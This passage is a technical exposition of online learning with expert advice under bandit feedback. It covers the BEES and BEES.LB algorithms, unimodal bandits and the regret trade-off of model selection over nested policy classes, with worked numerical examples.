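For α = 1, the entry term in the regret bound grows like i\*K and the within-epoch term like √(KT). When i\* is at most about √(T/K), the entry term is no larger in order, and the bound matches the best possible rate, √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. For ten articles, this limit on i\* is 100 after 100,000 rounds and 316 after a million. The limit grows with the square root of T, so the learner needs a hundred times as many rounds to allow for an expert ten times as far down the list.

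With the actual constants, the entry term overtakes the regret within epochs at a later position, because the constant on the regret within epochs is so large. Over a million rounds, the entry term adds 116 clicks per position and becomes the larger of the two only at about position 2,100. Beyond about position 6,500, the whole bound exceeds T.

An engineer applies domain knowledge by choosing the order of the list. One who cannot decide between two orders can take experts alternately from each. The best expert's position in the combined list is then at most twice its position in the better order.

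Meng and colleagues also consider what happens if i\* is random. With ten articles, if the chance that i\* lies beyond position i is 1/i, the chance that it lies beyond √(T/K) is 1% for 100,000 rounds and 0.1% for ten million. If the chance instead falls exponentially, say as e^(−0.05i), it is 0.7% for 100,000 rounds and about one in seven million for a million rounds. The learner does not need to know this distribution, which only describes how often the bound has the best rate.

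This argument is weaker than it looks because i\* is the best expert over the T rounds played, so it can change with T. If the list runs from simple policies to complex ones, the best expert over ten million visitors may well come later in the list than the best over 100,000. The chance of a good rate then increases with T only if i\* moves down the list more slowly than √T. If every expert has a slightly better one after it, there is no best expert, so Meng and colleagues set i\* to infinity and the bound gives no guarantee.

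The same proof limits the learner's shortfall against any expert j, because it never uses the fact that i\* is the best. Suppose the best expert is at position 5,000 and gets 300,000 clicks from a million visitors, while the one at position 20 gets 290,000. The bound on the shortfall against position 5,000 is 580,000 clicks, which is useless because it exceeds that expert's total. But the learner finishes at most 2,320 clicks behind the expert at position 20, which is 10,000 behind the best, so the learner is at most 12,320 behind the best. The learner can therefore do well with a long list if an expert nearly as good as the best appears early. This is a crude example of a bound that depends on the gaps between experts, which Meng and colleagues name as a subject for future work.

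### Growing the pool or fixing it in advance

A learner that knows T can more simply run Exp4.P once on the first T experts. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the regret is then of the same order, √(KT) up to logarithmic factors, whenever i\* is at most T. Its constants are also smaller. For ten articles and a million rounds, its bound is about 93,000 clicks, compared with 249,000 for BEES with i\* = 9, and it falls below T after about 6,100 rounds instead of 50,000. The same bound holds for every i\* up to a million, while the bound for BEES grows with i\*.

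BEES needs less computation than Exp4.P. If T is known to be 1,000,000, BEES extends its thirteenth epoch, which has 8,192 experts, to the end of the game. It uses about 5.6 billion pieces of advice over the whole game, while Exp4.P on a million experts uses a trillion, about 180 times as many. For α = 1, the computation of both algorithms grows at roughly the same rate with T, because the largest pool in BEES is also roughly proportional to T.

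The saving doesn't require a growing pool either. A learner could run Exp4.P on the first 8,192 experts throughout. That takes 8.2 billion pieces of advice, about one and a half times as many as BEES, and the bound is 79,000 clicks for every i\* up to 8,192. So if the learner knows T, a fixed pool of moderate size has a much better guarantee than BEES and needs a similar amount of advice.

A fixed pool could be much larger if regret were the only concern. Meng and colleagues calculate that Exp4.P could use on the order of δ · exp(√(T/(16K))) experts and still have regret of order K^(1/4)·T^(3/4), plus the difference in reward between the best expert in the pool and the best on the full list. For a million rounds and ten articles, that is around 10³³ experts, so computation limits the size of the pool long before regret does.

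BEES is useful mainly when T is unknown. A news site, for example, rarely knows how many visitors it will have before it replaces its system, and BEES can start another epoch if visitors keep coming. The number of epochs L is then also unknown, so the learner cannot give each epoch a failure probability of δ/L. It can instead give epoch l a failure probability of δ/(l(l+1)), since these add up to at most δ over any number of epochs.

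A learner that uses Exp4.P without knowing T would also have to restart it in ever longer blocks with ever larger pools, which amounts to BEES with a larger c. Setting c = C = 284 gives every epoch as many experts as rounds. Over a million rounds, the bound on the regret within epochs is then about 277,000, slightly more than before, but the loss before an expert enters the pool falls from 116 clicks per position to 2. The last epoch has 290,816 experts. Growing and truncating the pool are therefore two settings of one design, and the choice depends mainly on how much advice the learner can obtain.

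Meng and colleagues also argue that a growing pool can do better in practice. But the version that overtook Exp4.P in their simulations, BEES.LB, also skips experts it has ranked as worse.

### Other schemes that lengthen the list

The idea of admitting experts gradually predates BEES. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, presented what they believed to be the first algorithm for nonstochastic bandits with countably many arms. It treats every expert as an arm, so an observed loss counts only for the expert the learner followed. Each expert has a prior weight w, and the weights sum to at most 1. An expert becomes active in round (1/w)⁸, so only finitely many are active at any time.

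In round t the learner explores with probability t^(−1/4). When it explores, it draws an active expert with probability proportional to its prior weight and makes an importance-weighted estimate of that expert's loss. Otherwise it follows the expert with the lowest cumulative estimated loss, after a penalty for low prior weight and a random perturbation. The learner never restarts. It assigns experts that join late the largest possible estimated loss for every round they missed, so they cannot rank first as soon as they join.

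Poland and Hutter proved a regret bound of order (1/w)¹¹ + ln(1/w) · T^(7/8) · √(ln T) against an expert of weight w, even when the adversary reacts to the learner's choices. Poland (2005), in *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits*, lowered T^(7/8)√(ln T) to T^(3/4) with a simpler argument about adaptive adversaries. Poland also explained that admitting experts earlier reduces the power of 1/w but lets in experts of very small weight, so the learner divides losses by very small probabilities. The resulting noise makes the regret grow faster with T.

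With weights of 1/(i(i+1)), the second expert becomes active after about 1.7 million rounds and the ninth after about 4 × 10¹⁵. Poland and Hutter thought the bounds irrelevant in practice except for small pools. They aimed to show, and did show, that a learner whose experts are all the programs for a fixed universal computer can in the long run do as well as any computable strategy. They also let the chosen expert control the actions for longer and longer stretches, so that the learner can discover strategies whose benefits come only later, such as cooperating with an opponent who cooperates in return.

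Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023) had a similar aim in *Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning*. They wanted a learner whose average reward catches up with that of any fixed policy, under the weakest possible conditions on the contexts, such as the visitors' data. Their algorithm, EXPINF, plays in periods. In period i, which lasts i³ rounds, it runs a fresh copy of Exp3-IX, Neu's algorithm with implicit exploration, using the first i experts as arms. Ignoring logarithms, the regret in that period is about √(i · i³) = i², or 1/i per round. After n periods the learner has played about n⁴/4 rounds with a total regret of about n³/3, so its regret after T rounds grows like T^(3/4).

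The number of actions K does not appear in this bound, so it suits problems with very many or infinitely many actions. The learner also needs advice only from the expert it follows. But it never uses one click to score several experts, so its pool has to grow slowly. Blanchard and colleagues state the guarantee only for the first T^(1/8) experts, which is five after a million rounds. The ninth expert joins after 1,296 rounds, but the stated guarantee covers it only after about 43 million. The same proof would cover roughly the first T^(3/16) experts, or 13 after a million rounds, because expert j joins after about j⁴/4 rounds. The difference does not matter for long-run results, and *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) reuses EXPINF as a component with the original bound.

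A pool can grow even more slowly. *Computable universal online learning* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2025) gives an algorithm for yes-or-no predictions with full information that a computer program can carry out for any list of computable experts. Block k lasts 2^k rounds and restarts exponential weights on the first k experts. The paper's bound for a block swaps the numbers of experts and rounds, which makes the total regret look far too small. The standard bound gives total regret of order √(T ln ln T), which still grows more slowly than T, so the paper's conclusion stands. But the wait for an expert doubles with every position, and the thirtieth joins only after about a billion rounds.

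The table compares the schemes. BEES uses K = 10, α = c = 1 and a known T of 1,000,000, and the oldest scheme uses prior weights of 1/(i(i+1)). The rates omit logarithmic factors.

| Scheme | Rounds before the ninth expert joins | Experts in the pool at round 1,000,000 | Growth of regret with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEES | 812 | 8,192 | √T |
| EXPINF | 1,296 | 45 | T^(3/4) |
| Kalociński and Steifer, full information | 510 | 19 | √T |
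| Poland and Hutter, with the later bound | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | T^(3/4) |

BEES can have by far the largest pool because each click helps to score every expert in it.

None of these learners ever stops adding experts, because one it has not yet consulted could always be better than all the others. To stop, a learner must know something about the rest of the list. *ROI Maximization in Stochastic Online Decision-Making* (2019) studies a setting where it does. Tasks are random draws from a fixed distribution, and each policy decides how much data to collect before it accepts or rejects a proposal. The policies are listed in order of the maximum amount of data they may collect, and collecting data takes time. Once the learner has found a policy with a positive return, it can rule out policies that take too long to match it, regardless of which proposals they accept. With high probability, this leaves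 a finite set that contains every optimal policy, and the learner can then run an algorithm for finite pools on that set.

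## Ranking experts to skip the worse ones

BEES keeps adding experts and never drops one. It could skip some of them if rewards were known to follow a pattern along the list, such as rising to a single peak and then falling. In that case, if expert 300 earned more than expert 120, the peak must come after 120, so the learner can ignore the first 120 experts. Meng and colleagues built a version of BEES on this idea. It uses the weights that Exp4.R already computes to tell reliably which of two experts earned more.

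### From final weights to rankings

Exp4.R updates its weights as Exp4.P does, with 2N in place of N in the variance bonus. After T rounds, the logarithm of expert i's weight is

ln w_i = (p_min/2) · (estimated total reward of i + βV_i).

Here V_i is the expert's variance limit v added up over all rounds, p_min is √(ln N / (KT)) and β is √(ln(2N/δ) / (KT)). Exp4.R also computes a threshold for each expert:

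ε_i = (1 + V_i/(KT)) · ln(2N/δ).

If ln w_i − ln w_j is greater than ε_i, the learner ranks expert i as having earned more than expert j. With probability at least 1 − δ, all such rankings in the pool are correct and the regret bound for Exp4.R also holds. If neither expert's lead exceeds its threshold, the learner does not rank that pair.

The proof needs error limits in both directions. For its regret bound, Exp4.P only has to know how far it may have underestimated an expert. To rank i above j, the learner must also rule out that i looks good merely because of an overestimate. Overestimates are harder to control because they can be as large as 1/p_min in a single round. Meng and colleagues apply the Freedman-type inequality of Beygelzimer and colleagues twice to each expert, once in each direction, with a failure probability of δ/(2N) each time. This gives two limits that hold for all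 experts together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- The true total exceeds the estimate by at most √(ln(2N/δ)) · (V/√(KT) + √(KT)).
- The estimate exceeds the true total by at most ln(2N/δ) · √(KT/ln N) + V · √(ln N/(KT)).

Suppose ln w_i exceeds ln w_j by more than ε_i. By the formula for the weights, i's estimated lead is then more than 2ε_i/p_min + β(V_j − V_i). The proof subtracts the largest possible overestimate of i and underestimate of j from this lead. The part of j's error that depends on V_j is βV_j, which cancels the βV_j term in the lead. The threshold is large enough to cover the remaining errors, so i's true lead is positive.

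### How large a lead has to be

Take ten articles, δ = 0.05 and two experts whose variance terms V are both about KT. An expert has V = KT if, for example, it gives every article some probability and the learner follows its advice exactly, because each of the K terms in v is then 1. The bonuses of the two experts cancel, and the rule requires an estimated lead of more than

4 · ln(2N/δ) · √(K/(T ln N)) per round.

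The tenth epoch of BEES has 1,024 experts and 59,392 rounds. The threshold there is 21.2, so the rule requires one expert's weight to be about 1.7 billion times the other's. This takes an estimated lead of about 12,400 clicks over the epoch, or 0.21 per round. Overestimating the first expert can account for about 5,100 of these clicks, and underestimating the second for about 5,000. The true lead must therefore be at least 2,300 clicks, so the rule is more cautious than necessary. A threshold that only just covered the errors would require an estimated lead of 0.17 per round.

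Earlier epochs have far fewer rounds:

| Epoch | Experts | Rounds | Estimated lead needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 928 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,856 | 1.13 |
| 6 | 64 | 3,712 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 256 | 14,848 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,392 | 0.21 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 475,136 | 0.08 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no true lead can exceed 1 per round. In epoch 4, the learner would not rank even an expert that is always right above one that is always wrong, unless noise added more than 560 clicks, about six standard deviations, to the better expert's estimate. In practice, the learner cannot rank such a pair before the end of epoch 6, after 7,308 rounds. On a site where the best expert gets clicks from only 5% of visitors, no lead can exceed 0.05, and the learner must wait until the end of epoch 15, after about 3.8 million visitors.

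Experts with unusual advice are even harder to rank low. If the learner shows an expert's recommended articles only at the minimum probability, that expert's bonus is √(ln(2N/δ) / ln N) per round. This bonus is always more than 1, and is about 1.24 in the tenth epoch, so the expert's weight grows faster than that of a well-tested expert that gets a click from every visitor. The learner then starts testing the unusual advice again. The bonus therefore keeps the weights closer together than the rewards alone would, but they must be far apart for the learner to rank the experts.

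### One peak that never moves back

To turn rankings into a lower limit for the peak, Meng and colleagues assume that the experts are ordered by complexity and that, in every epoch, the experts' total rewards rise along this order to one peak and then fall, although neighboring experts may tie. They also assume that the peak can move between epochs, but only toward more complex experts.

This assumption is based on finite-time model selection in reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from rewards how to act over a sequence of steps. The designer has a series of nested model classes, each containing the one before. A small class may contain no good model, which causes *approximation error*. A large class contains better models, but the algorithm needs more data to find them, and until it has enough it has *estimation error*. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline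 Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tucker and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trade-off for learning from a fixed set of n data points. The standard regret bound there is the sum of a term that grows with the approximation error and a term of order √(ln M / n) for a class of M functions.

Suppose, for example, that the k-th class falls short of the best possible reward by 0.5/k + √(k/n) per round. With n = 1,000 data points the best class is the tenth, and with a million it is the hundredth. As the assumption requires, rewards rise up to the best class and fall after it, and the best class comes later in the list as data accumulate.

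Real model classes may not follow this pattern. Two features may be useful only together, so that adding the first lowers the reward and adding the second raises it again. Small classes can also be misleading. *Online Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, a 2020 paper on nested classes, warns that an algorithm using the wrong class may treat different situations as the same one, so that a poor policy looks good when evaluated within that class. Meng and colleagues call their setting stylized and expect real rewards to fluctuate around it.

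### BEES.LB

The new algorithm is BEES.LB, where LB stands for lower bound. It keeps the epochs and pool sizes of BEES but adds a lowest position, which starts at 1. In each epoch the learner does the following:

1. It takes as many experts as BEES would, counting from the lowest position instead of from the top of the list.
2. It runs Exp4.R on them with fresh weights.
3. It looks for experts that rank below some later expert, and moves the lowest position to just after the last of them.

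The third step is valid because rewards never rise after the peak, so if a later expert beats expert j, the peak comes after j. The learner can then also drop every expert before j, including those it could not rank.

Suppose expert 300 ranks above expert 120 at the end of epoch 10, and no expert after 120 ranks below a later one. With α = c = 1, the next pool contains experts 1 to 2,048 under BEES and experts 121 to 2,168 under BEES.LB. Expert 2,100 therefore joins after 118,668 rounds under BEES.LB, instead of 237,452 under BEES. Every pool needs the uniform expert, so it has to be added back separately if it was first on the list.

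Meng and colleagues state that the lowest position never passes i\*. This can be false when the peak moves, because i\* is the best expert over the whole game and may come before the peak of a late epoch. The regret bound still holds, because the first expert in the pool then lies between i\* and the current peak, so it earns at least as much as i\* in that epoch.

The proven bound for BEES.LB is the same as for BEES. In the worst case the lowest position stays at 1, for example if all experts are equally good. No other algorithm could gain much from this assumption in the worst case either. A list with one good expert among uniform ones satisfies the assumption, but its rewards are flat on both sides of the peak, so they don't show where the peak is.

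The design of BEES.LB also limits its gains in easier cases, because the lowest position can never move past the end of the current pool. Even if it moves as far as possible after every epoch, BEES.LB reaches any expert at most one epoch before BEES does. Since each epoch is twice as long as the one before, this roughly halves the loss from a late entry. The bound on regret within epochs does not improve, because the pools are just as large. Meng and colleagues hope to prove with gap-based bounds that BEES.LB learns much faster, but such a proof would have to show a benefit beyond earlier entry.

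They also describe a variant for a peak that stays in one place. If an earlier expert ranks above a later one, the peak must come before the later one, so the learner gets an upper limit too. From then on, it consults only the experts between the two limits, and the pool stops growing. The method resembles golden-section search, which finds a function's peak by repeatedly narrowing an interval, except that the learner cannot observe the function's values directly.

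### The simulation

Meng and colleagues compared BEES.LB with BEES and Exp4.P in a simulation with ten actions and rewards of 0 or 1. The first expert was uniform and the ninth was the best. In every round they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each probability in the experts' advice, so the single peak was only approximate. Only Exp4.P was given the horizon T, and it ran on the first T experts. Over ten runs, BEES.LB had lower average regret than the other two at long horizons. The researchers say it did better than Exp4.P because a learner that consults too many experts is more likely to get bad advice.

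The result is encouraging because Exp4.P on a fixed pool has the better proven bound. But the test was easy, since the noise nearly cancels over many rounds. In the tenth epoch, it changes an expert's total by only a few clicks, while changing the ranking would take thousands.

The position of the best expert also makes the lead over BEES hard to interpret. The best expert is ninth in the list and joins after 812 rounds under both algorithms, before the learner can rank anyone. Correct rankings can then remove only the first eight experts, and replacing them with eight from further down the list is a small change to a pool of thousands. The simulation did not test cases with the best expert far down the list, where skipping should matter most.

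A second peak would be a harder test. Suppose expert 20 earns 0.6 per round, expert 40 earns 0.2 and expert 60 earns 0.5. In the tenth epoch, expert 60 can rank above expert 40, and BEES.LB then drops the first 40 experts, including expert 20, the best one. The lowest position never moves back, so the learner would earn at least 0.1 less per round than expert 20 unless a later expert earns more than 0.5.

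### When order does reduce regret

Order provably helps in *stochastic unimodal bandits*, where each candidate is a separate arm whose rewards are independent draws with a fixed average. In *Unimodal Bandits*, Combes and Proutiere (2014) assume that every arm except the best has a neighbor with a strictly higher average. If the arms form a list, their averages therefore rise strictly up to the best arm and fall strictly after it.

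They prove that for long horizons, the lowest possible regret is about ln T times the sum, over the neighbors of the best arm, of

(best average − arm's average) / I.

Here I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two reward distributions, which measures how easily the learner can tell them apart. Without a known order, the sum runs over all the arms. Here it includes only the neighbors because, if the apparent best arm were not the best, one of its neighbors would be better, and a learner that keeps checking them would notice the mistake. On a list, an arm has at most two neighbors, however many arms there are.

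Their algorithm, OSUB, reaches this limit when rewards are 0 or 1. In each round, it finds the arm with the highest average reward so far, then plays whichever of that arm and its neighbors has the highest plausible average given the data. At regular intervals, it skips this comparison and plays the leading arm. If the leader is not the best arm, some neighbor is better and will eventually take the lead, so the learner moves toward the best arm.

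Combes and Proutiere tested OSUB on 17 arms with averages of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 and back down to 0.1. For this list, the lower limit is about 4.5 · ln T with the order and 15 · ln T without it. Over 50 runs of 100,000 rounds, the average regret was as follows:

| Algorithm | Uses the order | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| OSUB | Yes | 69 |
| KL-UCB | No | 265 |
| UCB | No | 449 |
| LSE | Yes | 11,500 |

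LSE, an earlier method by Jia Yuan Yu and Shie Mannor, discards parts of the list as golden-section search does. It fixes in advance how often to sample each arm, so it keeps sampling even when the answer is already clear. It beat OSUB only when the number of arms was more than about 60% of the number of rounds.

These results do not carry over to BEES.LB because they rely on fixed averages, which let the learner use old observations indefinitely, but in a nonstochastic game an expert that has done badly so far may do well from now on. Combes and Proutiere allow averages to drift slowly in a version of OSUB that uses only recent rounds. Its regret grows in proportion to T, at a rate that approaches zero as the drift slows.

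A long list is a problem even when the arms' averages are fixed. The finite-horizon bound for OSUB contains a term proportional to the number of arms, which makes it useless for an infinite list. *Best-Arm Identification in Unimodal Bandits* (2024) shows that a learner that must name the best arm with a chosen confidence needs, in the worst case, a number of samples proportional to the length of the list, whatever the confidence. This can happen when the averages are almost equal away from the peak, because the slope is then too small to guide the search. A higher confidence requires extra samples, and only three arms determine how many.

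### Newer work on ordered candidates

*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) studies a learner that must name the best arm after a fixed number of samples. For lists with one peak, the best earlier guarantee required on the order of 1/Δ² samples, where Δ is the smallest difference between any two neighbors. Two neighboring bad arms that differ by 0.001 would raise that to about a million samples, even if they are nowhere near the peak. The paper improves on this guarantee by converting algorithms that sample until they are confident into algorithms for a fixed budget. *Fast Online Learning with Gaussian Prior-Driven Hierarchical Unimodal Thompson Sampling* (2026) describes methods for choosing a radio beam that use the single peak in signal strength to narrow the search to the beams around the best one.

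Réveillard and Combes (2025), in *Multimodal Bandits*, allow several peaks, up to a known number. They show that testing only the neighbors of the peaks is no longer always optimal. If one of the smaller peaks is not really a peak, an arm far from every known peak could be the best, so the learner may have to test distant arms too. Computing how often to test each arm is also much harder, and they give the first practical algorithm for it.

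*Online Learning with Ordered Experts (via Two-point Feedback)* (Zuo, 2026) is the closest recent work to the setting of BEES.LB, because an oblivious adversary sets the losses. Here the actions are ordered, not the experts. The actions might be prices, and each expert recommends one per round, possibly a different one each time. Losses may rise and fall along the order by no more than 1 in total, which allows a single dip or peak of moderate size.

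Ranking the experts does not by itself improve the worst-case regret rate. With full information, regret is still of order √(T ln N). If the learner sees only the loss of the action it takes, regret is of order √(NT) for N up to T, the same as for N unrelated arms.

A second observation in the same round does help. The learner takes two of the recommended actions, incurs the average of their losses and sees both. The difference between the two losses shows how the loss changes between those two points in the order. By combining such differences, the learner can estimate the loss of every recommended action. Regret falls to order √T + N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The N remains because the learner may have to search for a single action with a loss of 0 when all the others have a loss of ½.

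In pricing, Zuo removes the N as well, because a buyer's answer to a price shows separately whether the seller lost a sale or charged too little. A seller can get answers to two prices from one buyer by offering two options. For prices of 0.4 and 0.6, the buyer can pay 0.2 for a half chance of getting the item or 0.5 to get it for certain. A buyer who values the item at 0.3 declines both, one who values it at 0.5 takes the half chance, and one who values it at 0.7 buys outright. On average, the seller earns the same as if they had charged each price half the time. Regret against the best fixed price then grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with T^(2/3) for a seller who can offer each buyer only one price.

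## The cost of not knowing how large a policy class is needed

BEES works down a list of single policies, but engineers often think in classes of policies, each containing the previous one and much larger. On the news site with ten articles, the smallest class might hold the three policies already in use. The next might add every way of assigning one article to each of 43 types of visitor, which makes 10⁴³ policies. As with the model classes behind BEES.LB, nobody knows beforehand whether the larger class is worth the extra data it requires.

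Such classes are *nested policy classes*, written Π₁ ⊂ Π₂ ⊂ … ⊂ Π_M, where |Π_m| is the number of policies in class m. Regret depends on the log-size ln|Π_m|, which is about 1 for the three policies and about 100 for the 10⁴³. If the engineers knew which class they needed, they could run Exp4 on it alone, with regret of order √(KT ln|Π_m|). The aim is to build a single learner that does about as well without knowing the class, with regret against each class that grows only with that class's own log-size.

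### What full information allows

Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2020), in *Open Problem*, point out that full information makes this possible. A variant of exponential weights has regret of order

√(T(ln|Π_m| + ln m))

against every class m at once. The only price for not knowing the class is ln m, which is 2.3 for the tenth class.

A simpler method does almost as well. *Model selection for contextual bandits* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo, 2019) describes running a separate learner on each of the M classes, with exponential weights on top that treat the learners as experts. Over T rounds, the top level adds at most √((T/2) ln M) to the regret, or about 340 for ten classes and 100,000 rounds. Each learner sees all the rewards in every round, so it learns equally fast whether or not the top level follows it.

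In 2020, Foster and colleagues asked whether bandit feedback allows the same, and offered $300 for the first solution. They ideally wanted regret of order √(KT(ln|Π_m| + ln m)), but would also have accepted T^α · (ln|Π_m|)^(1−α), for any fixed α from ½ up to but not including 1. The exponents have to add up to 1 so that regret grows more slowly than T whenever the log-size does, since a learner that knows the class can learn it in all those cases.

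### Why starting weights are not enough

An obvious attempt is to run Exp4 on all the policies with unequal starting weights. Class m gets a share proportional to 1/m², divided equally among its policies. In the regret bound, ln N then becomes L = ln|Π_m| + 2 ln m + 0.5, and the bound against class m is

L/η + ηKT/2.

The trouble lies in the learning rate η. Its best value is √(2L/(KT)), which depends on the very class that the learner does not know. For ten articles and 100,000 visitors it is 0.0014 if L = 1 and 0.014 if L = 100. Writing η as C√(2/(KT)) for some constant C turns the bound into

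√(KT/2) · (C + L/C).

With C = 1, the regret bound grows in proportion to L instead of √L. In the example, the bound is 1,400 clicks for L = 1, the same as a tuned learner's. For L = 100 it is 71,000, five times the tuned learner's 14,100. Once L reaches about 140, the bound exceeds T and guarantees nothing, while a tuned learner's bound stays below T until L reaches 5,000.

Exponential weights has the same tuning problem under full information, where adding a top level that chooses among several learners solves it. With bandit feedback, the learners below the top level have much noisier estimates. When Exp4 runs alone, it divides the feedback for an action by the probability of choosing that action and weights the action by the same probability, which limits the noise. Under a top level, these two probabilities can differ. If the top level follows a learner in only 1% of rounds, the actions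 that learner favors may be chosen a hundredth as often as its own probabilities specify. Its squared estimates can then be a hundred times as large on average, and its regret ten times as large.

### The trade-off

Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that this problem is not a weakness of Exp4. For any chosen C, a learner can have regret of order

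max{C, ln|Π_m|/C} · √(MKT)

against every class at once, up to logarithmic factors, and in the worst case almost nothing better is possible. The table shows what this means for the two classes on the news site. It gives the factor that multiplies √(KT), leaving out constants and √M.

| | Three policies, log-size 1 | 10⁴³ policies, log-size 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoped for | 1 | 10 |
| C = 1 | 1 | 100 |
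| C = 3 | 3 | 33 |
| C = 10 | 10 | 10 |

For 100,000 visitors, √(KT) is 1,000 clicks. Setting C = 1 keeps the full guarantee against the three current policies but gives no useful guarantee against the large class, because the regret bound there is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 clicks, or one for every visitor. With C = 10, the learner has the same regret as if it had run on the large class from the start, so the small class gives it no advantage.

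*A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (Freund, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) restates the limit in terms of the product of the two regrets, which must be at least of order T · ln|Π₂| unless the regret against the large class is already of order T. In the table, the factors for each of C = 1, 3 and 10 multiply to about 100, while the hoped-for factors multiply to 10.

Exp4 with unequal starting weights already has a bound of this form, since C + L/C is at most twice the larger of its two terms. Marinov and Zimmert's own upper bound is more general and holds even when the classes are not nested or have different actions. Their algorithm runs one copy of Exp4 per class under a top-level learner related to the Corral algorithm, which gives a copy a larger bonus as its probability of being followed falls. The bonus offsets the extra regret from noisier estimates, and C determines how large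 the bonuses are at the start. The bound includes the factor √M, but M can stay small because an engineer can drop classes until each log-size is at least double the one before, which leaves at most about 17 classes for 100,000 rounds.

### Why no learner can have both

Marinov and Zimmert prove the limit in two ways. One proof uses an adaptive adversary and a best article that keeps changing. One of the K articles is safe and always earns ½ + 7Δ/8 on average. The game has S phases, and in each phase one of the other articles, chosen at random, earns ½ + Δ on average, while the rest earn ½. The adversary ends a phase once the learner has shown the unsafe articles about K/(192Δ²) times, which is barely enough to find the best article and leaves no time to benefit from it. The limit holds even though the learner knows which phase it is in.

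The small class contains the K policies that always show the same article. The large class has a policy for every way of assigning articles to phases, so its log-size is about S ln K. The argument then runs as follows, leaving out constants:

1. Searching through a whole phase costs the learner about K/Δ compared with the safe article, so S phases cost SK/Δ.
2. Suppose the learner guarantees regret of at most C√(KT) against the small class. If the adversary sets Δ slightly below (S/C)√(K/T), the learner cannot afford to search through every phase.
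3. It therefore gets stuck in some phase, mostly showing the safe article, and loses about Δ per round to the policy that knows the best one.
4. Over T rounds this comes to about (S/C)√(KT), which is the trade-off with S in place of the log-size.

This proof applies to every algorithm but depends on an adversary that reacts to the learner. If rewards are random and their distribution changes S times regardless of what the learner does, existing algorithms achieve regret of √(SKT), up to logarithmic factors, without knowing S.

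The other proof needs no adversary, because contexts and rewards are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A safe policy always takes the third of three actions, which has reward ½ + Δ/4. Each of k other policies recommends action 1 or 2, and in every round exactly one of those two actions has reward 1. Either each of the k policies is right with probability ½, or one of them is right with probability ½ + Δ/2 and the rest with probability ½. Only taking action 1 or 2 reveals which of the k policies were right.

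If all k policies are guessing, each such test adds Δ/4 to the learner's regret against the safe policy. The learner needs on the order of (ln k)/Δ² tests to find a good policy, because the luckiest of many guessers also looks good. Marinov and Zimmert's main new step is to show that it needs about as many tests just to tell whether a good policy exists. If its regret against the safe policy is to stay at or below C√T, it can run only about 4C√T/Δ tests, which is too few when Δ is a small multiple of (ln k)/(C√T). The learner then stays with action 3 even when a good policy exists, and loses on the order of (ln k/C)√T.

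This argument covers only *proper* algorithms, which choose a policy in each round without looking at the context and then follow it. Exp4 is proper. An improper algorithm could look at the recommendations first and use them to decide when to test. For improper algorithms, Marinov and Zimmert proved a weaker result that still answers the 2020 question.

| Contexts and rewards | Algorithms covered | What the proof rules out |
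|---|---|---|
| Set by an adaptive adversary | All | Beating the trade-off, up to factors of M and ln K |
| Drawn from a fixed distribution | Proper | Beating the trade-off, up to factors of M and K |
| Drawn from a fixed distribution | All | Regret of order T^α · (ln\|Π_m\|)^(1−α) for any α below 1 |

An example with a large class shows why the hoped-for guarantee fails. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, the guarantee would limit regret against a class with a log-size of 1,000 to about √(1,000,000 × 1,000), or 31,600. But a learner with regret of √T against a single safe policy would have regret of 1,000 × √T against the large class, which equals the number of rounds.

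These results describe growth rates, and their constants are very loose. The proof for proper algorithms requires a log-size of at least 2,560C², so even with C = 1 it does not strictly apply to a log-size of 100. On classes of that size, an algorithm might do somewhat better than the figures in the table.

### The same trade-off for separate arms

*The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) had already found a similar trade-off for K separate arms. Its example is a company that explores new strategies but wants especially low regret if its existing strategy turns out to be the best. If the learner's regret against one favored arm is at most B over T rounds, its regret against some other arm must be at least of order KT/B. For ten arms and 100,000 rounds, equal treatment gives a regret of about 1,000 against every arm. Lowering this to 100 for one arm raises it to 10,000 for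 another, and lowering it to 10 raises it to 100,000, which equals the number of rounds.

This is because checking the other arms adds regret. To keep its regret against them below R, the learner must notice any arm that beats the favorite by more than about R/T per round, which takes about (T/R)² pulls of each arm. If an arm is worse than the favorite by R/T, those pulls add T/R to the regret. Checking all the other arms therefore adds about KT/R, which must be at most B.

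Under full information, the learner would see every arm's reward in each round, and a large starting weight on a favored arm would keep regret against it low while adding little to the regret against the others. Lattimore called the bandit result "elegant, but disappointing". For random rewards, he also gave an algorithm that matches the limit up to a constant. It computes an upper confidence bound for each arm, subtracts the regret per round that the engineer has chosen to allow against that arm, and pulls the arm with the highest result. Arms with looser guarantees therefore need a higher upper confidence bound to be pulled.

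Lattimore's result left open whether policies face the same trade-off, because policies share K actions and one reward helps to score many of them. Marinov and Zimmert's limit for policies has the same form as Lattimore's, but with ln|Π_m| in place of K. Sharing actions makes a large class far easier to search, but the trade-off remains.

### Why Best Expert Search does not break the limit

BEES has regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, without being given the best expert's position i\*, provided that expert comes early enough in the list. This does not contradict Marinov and Zimmert's impossibility result. If class m consists of the first m experts, the ideal regret is √(KT ln i\*), but the BEES bound has a factor of about ln T in place of ln i\*, a difference that Õ notation omits. Over a million rounds, the last BEES pool has 8,192 experts, and ln 8,192 is 9.0. If the best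 expert is ninth, ln i\* is only 2.2, so the BEES bound is about twice the ideal regret.

This corresponds to C = √(ln T) in the trade-off. Any expert among the first T has ln i\* ≤ ln T, so max{C, ln i\*/C} is at most √(ln T), or about 3.7 for a million rounds.

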